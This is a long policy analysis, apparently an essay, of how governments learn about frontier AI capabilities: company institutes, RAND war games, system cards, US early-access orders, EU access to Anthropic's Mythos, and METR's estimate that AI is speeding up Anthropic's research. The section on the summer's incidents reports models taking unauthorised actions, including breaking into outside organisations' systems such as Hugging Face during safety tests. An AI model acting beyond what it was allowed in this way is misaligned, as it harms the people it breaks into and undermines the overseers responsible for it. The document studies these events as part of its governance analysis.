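Both companies have also appointed people to think publicly about the future. Anthropic opened the Anthropic Institute in March 2026 under co-founder Jack Clark. It combines three existing teams, which test the limits of Anthropic's models, study how people use AI, and track AI's effects on jobs and the economy. Its first hires included Matt Botvinick, formerly of Google DeepMind, to work on AI and the rule of law, and the economist Anton Korinek.

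Anthropic promised that the institute would use its inside information to report candidly on the technology. In the same announcement, Anthropic said it was expanding its public policy team and opening its first office in Washington. The policy team has its own head and its own positions, including on export controls and energy costs. A government that relies on the institute's findings will therefore also hear from other Anthropic staff who want particular laws.

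The institute's research agenda, which Anthropic (2026) published in May, includes the question of how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI far faster than the normal pace of progress. Another question is what kind of tabletop exercise would really test the decisions of a company's leaders, its board and governments. The agenda also covers who should be able to slow an intelligence explosion, and whether an AI crisis would need something like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, perhaps between a company and a state.

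Anthropic listed these as open questions, which suggests that it did not yet have an exercise it thought adequate. A useful exercise would bring together a company's actual chief executive, directors and regulators, so that the people who would respond to a real emergency could practise doing so. They would also need realistic figures for how fast the company's research was speeding up, because such figures would be their warning in a real emergency. Anthropic redacted much of this evidence from METR's report, so it might hesitate to show it to officials.

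Anthropic expects the institute's work to affect how the company releases models and to inform the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose mission is to keep Anthropic acting for the long-term benefit of humanity.

OpenAI's equivalent, its mission alignment team, was much smaller. The team promoted the company's stated mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone. In February 2026 OpenAI broke it up, moved its seven employees elsewhere and gave their leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of chief futurist, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported. OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation, according to *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’* (Panda, 2026).

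In OpenAI's *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, Achiam described the job as studying how the world will change in response to AI and giving policymakers early notice of problems. His one named colleague was Jason Pruet, a physicist who had worked in the US national laboratories and the intelligence community. In a paper on international security, Achiam, Pruet and others at OpenAI argued that experts' wide disagreement about how fast AI will advance is itself dangerous, because it gives states more room to misjudge one another.

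Achiam also worked on regulation with Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs. Achiam left on 24 July 2026, less than six months after taking the post. According to 莊's Chinese-language article *OpenAI再失一名元老！首席未來學家月底離職、服務逾9年、敢跟馬斯克拍桌*, he gave no particular reason, and OpenAI had not named a successor when he announced his departure. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed him among several people who left OpenAI's safety and alignment teams that summer, including the head of safety systems. OpenAI's research staff produce the forecasts of its own models, so his departure probably did little to weaken the company's internal forecasting, but policymakers lost someone whose job was to share some of that thinking with them.

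### A scenario that argues for a policy

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) describes two scenarios for 2028, when the company expects "transformative AI" to have arrived. In the first, American officials have tightened controls on selling advanced chips to China. They have also acted against distillation attacks, in which Chinese developers use thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and train their own models on them. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the second, officials have left the chip controls unchanged or loosened them. Chinese models are only a few months behind, cheap Chinese AI is spreading through poorer countries, and the Chinese military's hackers have become more dangerous.

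Anthropic then asks the government to adopt the policies that separate the two futures, which are closing the gaps in the chip controls, restricting distillation, and promoting American AI abroad. Some of these would also help Anthropic's business, since limits on distillation would protect its models from imitators and export promotion could win it customers. The policies may still be right, and the company openly presents the paper as its own view. But it wrote the scenarios to recommend a decision, unlike Shell, which used scenarios to test one.

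The paper's weakness is that it describes only two of the four futures created by its two uncertainties, which are whether the United States tightens its controls and whether Chinese developers catch up. It covers the future in which Anthropic's policy works and the one in which the absence of that policy does harm. It leaves out the future in which the United States tightens its controls and China catches up anyway, perhaps with its own chips. An official deciding on export controls should examine that future most closely, because the policy fails in it.

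Anthropic gives reasons to think that future unlikely. It cites a forecast that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. It also argues that China cannot make up the difference with better algorithms, because finding them takes computing power too. These are serious arguments, but Anthropic could still have written out that future and listed what it would require, as Shell's planners did with their three miracles.

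In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticizes the choice of only two scenarios. He also doubts that a country with models as good as America's would quickly gain a military or economic advantage from them. Electricity took decades to change armies, and Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, the downsides of export controls matter more, including the risk that they push China to build its own chip industry.

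Ding also jokes that transformative AI is always two years away, since Amodei wrote in January 2025 that it would come in 2026 or 2027. This point is weaker, because METR's time horizons have grown so fast that a forecast can slip by a year and still be roughly right. His argument about adoption holds up better, because a model can be very capable long before an army or a company has reorganised itself to use it. His example is an OpenAI team that built a software product without writing any code by hand, and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up after the AI. Anthropic might reply that better models will do the cleaning up themselves. Neither side can settle that by pointing to past technologies, because none of them could help with its own adoption.

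Ding worries most that policymakers outside the field will defer to the company's technical knowledge. Other people publish AI scenarios too, and *AI 2027* is the best known, but a developer's scenario has extra authority because readers assume it draws on private evidence. Readers can check most of the paper for themselves, because its case about chips, smuggling and Chinese adoption relies on public reports and outside analyses.

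### Games outside the companies

The Pentagon has run war games for decades, but the most detailed published accounts of exercises on advanced AI come from outside government. RAND started the Infinite Potential games on its own initiative and pays for them from its own income and from gifts, including from philanthropic funders. Serving officials from the Pentagon, the State Department, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies played in the Robot Insurgency runs at RAND's invitation.

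By about October 2025, RAND had run 52 games using nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours, according to Girven, who works on the project. That is about 13 players per game, given a typical length of two hours. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations. The scenarios include an energy crisis in Europe, another on the Korean peninsula, and mass unemployment. RAND's reports cover overlapping sets of games, so adding their totals would count some games more than once.

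In several of the games, a government needs to find out what an AI company has built. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) is based on a scenario in which China announces a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a year. AGI roughly means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. An American company then says that it has already built AGI and asks Washington for immediate support. Girven lists credible technical verification first among the needs that came up across six runs. Without it, the president's advisers would have to rely on the company's own claim when deciding whether to back it.

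RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* draws on 26 games in which players faced a slower crisis. In nearly all of them, players warned that AI could eliminate whole categories of jobs faster than unemployment systems and retraining schemes could respond. They also repeatedly worried that a few AI companies could become strong enough to resist oversight. RAND's recommendations include giving the government the ability to evaluate frontier models itself instead of relying on what companies report.

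RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* similarly recommends that the government have a better view of frontier AI development. The recommendation came from seven games about a Chinese influence campaign that exploits American anger over AI and ends in physical attacks on data centres and other AI infrastructure. Former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers played the government.

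The agreement across such different crises is suggestive, but the findings are not independent, because one organisation designed the games, chose the players and wrote up the results. For the economic games, it also used an in-house AI tool to combine the notes before people checked the summary. Players who spend two hours in the role of a president's adviser with too little information will also naturally ask for more. The games give good reason to think that officials would feel the lack of their own AI expertise in a crisis, but they cannot show how much better decisions would be with it.

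In *Intelligence Rising*, an older exercise, players explore possible AI futures. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 games over four years by having an expert in structured interviewing question the three senior facilitators. The facilitators had seen races between AI developers make the simulated world less stable, and had seen players struggle to reconcile the interests of companies with those of countries. They also stressed how much international cooperation mattered for avoiding catastrophe. This evidence rests on what three people noticed and remembered. Like Goldhamer and Speier with their political games, the researchers make a stronger case when they present the game as a way to teach participants how uncertain the future is.

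### How the two kinds of exercise differ

A company can base an exercise on a model it already has. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that staff at the big developers work with new models weeks before their public release and see early training data on later ones months ahead. If a scenario requires an AI agent to break into a power company, the developer can test whether its latest model could manage the first few steps, while RAND has to guess. But RAND can ask former deputy secretaries how a cabinet department would respond, whereas a company planning for a hostile Congress has to rely on its lobbyists and recent hires from government.

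OpenAI's exercises involve its own teams, so at least some of the players would have to act in a real emergency, but there is no public sign that government officials take part. RAND's games have included people from both industry and government, but most players represented offices they did not hold, and a former official who handles the game well would not be making the decisions in a real emergency. The joint drill that Anthropic's institute asks about would need both company staff and government officials, playing the roles they actually hold.

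RAND publishes its exercise scenarios, a rough description of who took part, and its conclusions, but AI companies publish almost nothing about their own exercises. They have some good reasons. A detailed scenario for bringing down the banking system could help an attacker, and people speak more freely when nobody will quote them. A company may also want to avoid a written record that its executives expected a disaster, because a lawyer could later use it in court. Bank supervisors deal with a similar problem by setting the stress test scenarios themselves and requiring banks to hand over the results.

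A company can act on an exercise immediately, by delaying a release, tightening security or sending someone to Congress. Anthropic, for example, says its research on threats fed into Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview. RAND can only make recommendations. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, which draws partly on RAND's games, suggests that developers keep a separate team for AI risk and set formal routes for raising concerns, but developers are free to ignore it. Players in the Robot Insurgency runs wanted the government to have a plan for finding infected systems and shutting them down. They said the United States had neither thought through such a plan nor built the means to carry it out.

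## How governments learn about a new capability

Government officials mostly learn about a new AI capability from the company that built it. The company may publish a report, let a public body test the model before release, or brief officials in private. Some laws now require reports, but companies still do most of this voluntarily and usually decide what to share and when. In RAND's games, by contrast, an expert tells the players what has happened and answers their questions.

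### Published reports

Developers usually publish a long technical report, often called a system card, when they launch a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is about 245 pages long and covers how well the model finds and exploits software flaws, whether it could help someone make biological weapons, and how it misbehaved in tests. Anthropic chose what to report and when. Most officials read a system card at the same time as everyone else, so they are reacting to a model they had no chance to prepare for.

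Governments also have to take some conclusions on trust. Anthropic's internal index of capability had recently risen between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the company placed the turning point. A government would want to know whether this was because AI had started to speed up its own development. Anthropic concluded that it was not, partly because the researchers behind the gains said that earlier models had given them little help. The company called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details of the research were sensitive. Outside reviewers received more detail, but an official who had only the system card could not check the conclusion.

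Companies also write the standards that their reports apply. *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* (Bello, 2026) describes a threshold Anthropic had set for models that could "significantly help" certain groups make chemical or biological weapons. In April 2026 the company acknowledged that its new Claude Opus 4.7 met that wording if read very literally, though it said the model did not pose the level of risk it had intended the threshold to capture. It rewrote the threshold in May. Fixing a badly worded threshold is sensible, but a regulator relying on these reports would have seen the standard change a month after a model arguably met it.

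### Early access

Early access lets a public body test a model before its release, which gives officials their own evidence. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI both have it through the voluntary agreements described earlier. The company decides which model and version to hand over, and how long before launch. The agency then runs its own tests and may find something the company missed or would not have mentioned.

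Neither agency can stop a release, but their reviews are still worth having. If testers find that a model can break into a government network, they can warn the people who defend it. Such a review does not hold a company to account, however. Hatheway (2026) argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight, and points out that CAISI describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government.

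The agency also has to choose between testing a model early and testing it accurately. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview during a limited period in March 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, the version that Anthropic's partners received in April was much stronger than an early internal one. Testing an early version gives the agency more time to prepare than waiting for the finished model, but the agency may underestimate what the finished model can do.

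### Private briefings

In a private briefing, the company chooses which officials to tell and what to tell them. It can share information that would be dangerous to publish, and the officials can quietly repair their own systems. But they may be unable to check what the company tells them or explain to a legislature why they acted.

Suppose a company's model found a weakness in the cryptography that protects messages and payments. Publishing the details could help attackers, so the company might reasonably tell only a few officials. The public and any government it had not briefed would then have to rely on the company's assurance that the danger was under control.

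It would also matter which officials heard first. In the United States, they might work for the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. It might want to keep such a weakness secret for longer than a bank or an allied government would.

### Thirty days in the United States

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created the current US arrangement for early government access to advanced AI models. It provides for up to 30 days of access before a model's release. The period was 90 days in a draft of the order, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

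The director of the NSA decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using a classified benchmark of the model's hacking ability. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The order sets no minimum period of access. Developers can decline to take part, because the order does not authorise any compulsory licence or clearance.

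Trump seems to have wanted the 30 days for cyber defence. In the rest of the order, he told agencies to strengthen their defences and to set up a clearinghouse, with industry's voluntary help, to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. An agency that receives a model a month early can use it to find flaws in its own systems, but early access doesn't give it the power to delay the model's release.

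The benchmark measures only hacking, so a model that made it much easier to design a pathogen would not qualify on the basis of that ability, though CAISI tests for biological and chemical risks under separate agreements. The 30 days are counted back from a planned release, so there is no date to count from if a company intends to keep a model for its own researchers. A developer may consult the government about a model still under development, so a worried company could alert officials much earlier, but the order leaves that decision to the company.

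Officials finished the detailed rules by early August and discussed them with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House on 4 August, but did not publish them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the rules apply to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks, though a person familiar with the briefing told her that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models as close as possible to ready for launch, which helps make the tests accurate but gives the government less warning of new capabilities.

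Nolan also cites an Axios report that a company's own staff would have limited access to a model during the review. If so, the review would restrict internal use, which other AI governance proposals have often overlooked. It would also give companies a reason to submit late, because researchers who depend on a new model would lose some of its benefit for up to a month.

The rules appear to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nolan notes that this excludes the Chinese models that most worry American officials. This may matter little in practice, since Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are unlikely to voluntarily give the American government an unreleased model, and officials can download it once it is released. American open-weight developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

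The rules were still secret in September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review or even say whether one had taken place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the process "productive". Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, objected that rules known only to the companies could not protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally opposes such rules, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" created in private.

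The government has some reason to keep the benchmark secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to score just below the threshold. Why it should conceal which models it has reviewed is less clear.

### The order and accord of 29 September

On 29 September Trump signed another executive order and, with the leaders of six companies, a voluntary accord. The order replaces the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Federal agencies must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" as far as the law permits, and The Tribune's *Trump signs morally binding agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars* quotes a further instruction not to acknowledge the old terms. Kumari's *US AI accord* reports that the order also called for a proposed federal definition within 60 days.

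For now, the new term covers the same technologies as the old one. Bello objects that if every AI system already counts as superintelligence, the word can no longer mark the point at which a more capable system needs closer checks. That could make future laws and treaties unclear. The new term does not change the June arrangement, which depends on the NSA's benchmark.

Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes much of the text. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including checking that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team and an independent outside auditor each check that these controls work. A committee of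 independent directors receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". The accord creates no new legal duties and establishes no common auditor or testing method, but the companies agreed to meet to develop shared standards.

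If the companies keep their promises, the accord should produce valuable evidence about internal models, because the monitoring begins during training. But the findings go to a company's directors, and none of the four layers requires anyone to send them to a public body. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomes the accord's flexibility and notes a suggestion that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company for breaking a public promise. The commission would first have to find out about the breach.

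### Claude Mythos Preview from February to September

Early signs in training suggested that Claude Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. Anthropic was worried enough to hold a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, before letting staff use an early version widely on 24 February 2026. The public had no account of the model at that point, and Anthropic's most recent risk report covered models only up to Claude Opus 4.6, which was weaker.

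| Date in 2026 | Event | Weeks since staff began wide use |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic makes an early version available to its staff | 0 |
| March | METR tests an early version | 1–5 |
| 7 April | Anthropic publishes its report and announces limited access for partners | 6 |
| April | The UK AI Security Institute tests the model | 5–9 |
| 29 May | European Commission officials meet Anthropic, which then offers access to the EU's cybersecurity agency | 13 |
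| 2 August | The EU's powers over the most capable general-purpose models become enforceable | 23 |
| 10 September | The Commission confirms that its agency is testing the later Mythos 5 | 28 |

Some officials knew about the model before April. Anthropic had given it to outside testers, including government organisations, and used their findings in the risk assessment it published on 7 April. Most governments first learned of the model from the announcement. By then Anthropic had decided against a general release because of the model's hacking ability, which was about seven months ahead of the existing trend on Epoch AI's cyber index.

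Anthropic's own safety policy did not require it to hold the model back. The company judged the risk too great and instead offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, on terms that limited them to cybersecurity work. Hatheway accepts that people saw this as responsible, but says it shows how much the public depends on the judgment of a few executives. A less cautious company with the same model could have released it.

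The June order would not have helped governments much in this case, even if Trump had signed it earlier. American officials would have gained a month at most, and only if Anthropic had chosen to take part. That month would have begun on 8 March at the earliest, 30 days before the release to partners and 12 days after staff began using the model widely.

Europe waited much longer for access. Most of the first partners were American companies, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, and the European Commission asked for weeks without success. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to the Commission asking that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, get access. Anthropic declined an invitation to discuss the model with members of the parliament and ENISA, reportedly because of the short notice.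 IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes a Commission spokesperson warning that the EU would "ensure to receive" access, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August.

Anthropic made its offer just after the meeting on 29 May. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would be the first EU agency to join Project Glasswing, the programme for selected partners. *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos* (Dubois and Murgia, 2026) reported that Anthropic had not previously extended access beyond the United States and Britain. The two sides still had to agree on conditions. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* explains that the EU also had to arrange suitable security before it could receive the model. Anthropic was therefore not necessarily responsible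 for all of the delay after May.

The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). Anthropic had a newer version by then, Mythos 5.1, but Techzine reported in *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* that ENISA did not receive it. Neither side said exactly which configuration ENISA was testing, which matters because a model can appear much less capable with its safeguards on.

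OpenAI moved faster. In May it offered the Commission, European governments and businesses security briefings and a cybersecurity version of its model. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that ENISA had access within about a week. ENISA had already received GPT-5.6-Cyber, so it probably did not have to negotiate everything from scratch.

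It is unclear how much the EU's new powers contributed. Both companies made their offers before 2 August, when the Commission's enforcement powers began, but both knew the date was coming. The Commission has not said whether this pressure led to the agreement with Anthropic. ENISA can use the tests to help Europe defend itself, but it is also unclear what would happen if they revealed a serious problem. The EU AI Office is responsible for enforcement and started that work with 36 people.

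### When companies disclosed the summer's incidents

Companies also decide when to report that something has gone wrong. In the summer of 2026, several disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during safety tests. OpenAI's researchers traced one such breach, of the AI company Hugging Face, back to early May. They gave a detailed public account of it in the first week of August, three months after that date, though OpenAI had already disclosed the breach.

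Anthropic disclosed its first incidents in the last week of July and published a fuller assessment on 9 September. Meta disclosed one in the first week of August. Nolan does not say when either company learned of the breaches, so the delay before disclosure cannot be calculated from this account. A regulator enforcing a disclosure deadline would need the date of discovery and might have to ask the company for it.

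In July, during cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The institute had made this public by 6 August. Britain therefore had direct experience of how Mythos 5 could misbehave while ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was still waiting to test it.

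### Countries with and without developers

A company can have good reasons to limit access. Each additional recipient of a model that can break into networks increases the risk that someone will steal it, and Anthropic could not have vetted every interested government in April. But when two companies treat the same European agency so differently, governments cannot plan for when they will learn about the next model.

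The United States is in the strongest position because it can summon executives to the White House and test models in classified settings. It and Anthropic kept cooperating even while they were in open conflict. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. By May, Tom's Hardware reports, Anthropic had renegotiated its testing agreement with CAISI. That agreement and OpenAI's, both in place since 2024, now reflected the administration's priorities.

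Britain had access to Mythos Preview before the EU did, although it is home to Google DeepMind and not to Anthropic or OpenAI. Its institute had been testing frontier models since 2023, so it had staff and procedures ready. The EU had a larger market and a stronger law, but it had to put much of the staff and procedures in place after the model existed. A smaller country could copy the British approach more easily than it could attract a frontier developer, though a company might see little reason to deal with dozens of national institutes.

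Governments without such an institute depend on published reports and what their allies tell them. Leaders from 29 countries and the European Commission, including Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, have backed a call by Finland and Norway for an institution that could bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds. Bello points out that the states would first have to agree on the thresholds, and then have a way to know when a model had crossed one. Knowing this will be hardest for a model its developer uses internally and has not announced.

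Even a government that has an agreement with a company may lose access. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, argues that the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 showed that the American government could cut off European access overnight, without Europe having any say. The EU can now legally demand access from a developer, but EU law does not bind the American government.

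## How far internal models run ahead of public ones

A government that waits for a release learns about a model weeks or months after the company's own researchers have started using it. The best evidence on how much this delay matters comes from METR. On 5 November 2026 it reported on 11 weeks of work inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

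### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October on a deep-access evaluation, an outside assessment that uses a company's confidential data, internal models and staff interviews. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of the speed-up came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it.

Besides its computing figures and forecasts, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for internal models and records of how efficient its methods had become. METR's summary of what it received, quoted by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, also lists headcounts, spending on AI agents, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews left out some particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic refused a few requests for data. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR worked from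 records of the unreleased models and did not ask to try them.

Three of these models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, were better than anything the public had used. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October.

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and METR had the right to tell readers when it did so and whether the conclusions depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence, so the conclusions did depend on missing material. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made the work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*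 (2026) reproduces his statement that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster.

His second reason is serious for anyone who thinks faster progress is more dangerous. A company protecting its lead would also be expected to give that reason, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason counted. Neither reason would prevent Anthropic from showing officials the full report in confidence. Mowshowitz backs a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

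### Twice as fast, give or take

METR's main published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's in-house capability index. METR found that Anthropic's models had gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that the company made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

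The true uncertainty is wider than the interval, which covers only the error in each model's score. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed. Brinsa reports that other assumptions gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fitted the data about equally well. If the hardest benchmarks are closer together in difficulty than METR assumed, a model that has just begun to solve them has improved less than its score suggests.

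METR judged overall that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and members of the team disagreed with one another. The estimate may be too high because the index favours work that is easy to check, or because Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow. It could also be too low. According to the summary that uncutnews.ch translated, there were signs that some growth rates were still rising and that the index has at times understated the growth in real-world effects.

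The philosopher Toby Ord estimates a speed-up of only about 1.4 from the same scores, because he allows for a one-off jump in ability. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much bigger training run than its predecessors, and bigger runs usually bring such a jump. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of the evidence that Anthropic had not redacted. Rodriguez, who reports the exchange, adds that the redacted evidence made METR take the doubling more seriously. That is a fair answer to the charge that METR misread a graph, but outside readers can't choose between 1.4 and 2 except by trusting METR.

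### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's current speed-up to AI, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. On this estimate, if Anthropic was moving at twice its old pace, it would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR stressed that the estimate was very uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a number. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the speed-up. Causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the speed-up began, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

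Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them. Most of the benefit still came from this kind of assistance. Anthropic's own figures, which Rodriguez cites, suggest that by August Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research work from start to finish under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year.

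Staff gave much higher figures when Anthropic asked them about their own productivity. In informal emoji polls on Slack, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive in October, up from about half that with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. People had put little effort into their answers, and one person's productivity differs from the company's pace. For example, an engineer who can set up an experiment in an hour may still wait a week for the chips to run it.

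In May, METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report to argue that the danger from automated research was very low. METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". Records of output can also mislead. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

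Still, a 12-fold gain for individuals could be compatible with a twofold gain for the company. Cotra (2026), who is at METR but did not work on the project or see the unredacted report, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. AI improves through better methods and more computing power. If each had contributed half of past progress, and computing power kept growing as before, methods would have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double.

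Better methods in turn require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model that gives the two equal weight, tripling the rate of discovery without extra computing power takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty at each step, Cotra estimates four to nine times as much. She then raises this to about ten, because the easiest discoveries are made first and Anthropic has been working through them faster. This is close to what the staff reported, but the match is weaker support than it looks, since Cotra chose simple assumptions at every step and says a substantially higher or lower number is plausible.

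### What outsiders could not see in the trend

In August 2026 Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) noted that the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. In the private version, which METR could read, Anthropic expressed more doubt. Its central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, and although the company thought this more likely too high than too low, it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures.

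Anthropic's safety policy uses a factor of two as a threshold for stronger safeguards. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. In the first week of November, Anthropic's stock-market filing said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to Rodriguez, a later filing said the company had crossed it. Investors and officials therefore got a clear public answer about three months after the company had privately thought that it might have crossed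 the threshold.

On the index, including the unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up only from Anthropic's published 1.7 to METR's 1.9, a small difference compared with the margin of error. The new models mattered more as evidence about the shape of the trend.

Anthropic had estimated that its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 improved by about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, while Opus 4.7 scored only about one point above it. An official could reasonably conclude from these results that Mythos was a one-off and that progress was otherwise continuing as before. Mowshowitz was always sceptical of this reading but accepts that it was consistent with the public models.

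If the line instead became 1.9 times as steep in October 2025, Anthropic's best model would pull away from the old trend by about 12 points a year. It would be five or six points above the old line by the spring of 2026, roughly where Mythos Preview was, and about 12 points above by October. After a one-off jump, it would still be only about six points above in October. The two explanations fitted equally well in the spring, and by the autumn only someone with the newest models' scores could tell them apart. METR had those scores, and they made a lasting increase in slope look more plausible than a one-off jump.

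A government's forecast depends heavily on which trend it uses. Continuing the old line for a year gives a gain of 13.6 points, while the steeper one gives about 26. Under the rule of thumb that Naam cites, each five-point gain doubles the length of task a model can complete reliably. An official who used the old line when the steeper one was correct would therefore expect next year's models to handle tasks only about a fifth as long as they could.

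Release dates can hide a speed-up even if a company eventually releases every model. If the delay before release stays at three months, the public sees the correct rate of progress, three months late. If the delay grows, progress looks slower than it is. Suppose internal models gain 26 points in a year, up from 13.6 the year before, while the delay lengthens from two months to six. The public sees those 26 points arrive over 16 months, or 19.5 points a year. The rate of progress has nearly doubled, but it appears to have risen by a factor of only 1.4. METR avoided this problem for Anthropic by using the date on which most employees got access to each model, which outsiders rarely know.

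### Converting the gap into months

The release lag is the time between staff at a company being able to use a model and the public being able to use one as capable. In November 2026 Jacob Brinton estimated that internal models were ahead by about five index points on average. Dividing five by the number of points that models gain in a year, and multiplying by 12, gives the lag in months:

| Growth rate used | Points per year | Lag in months |
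|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trend up to Opus 4.6 | 13.6 | 4.4 |
| Epoch AI's figure since late 2024 | 14 | 4.3 |
| OpenAI's in-house figure | 16.4 | 3.7 |
| Anthropic's earlier trend × 1.3 | 17.7 | 3.4 |
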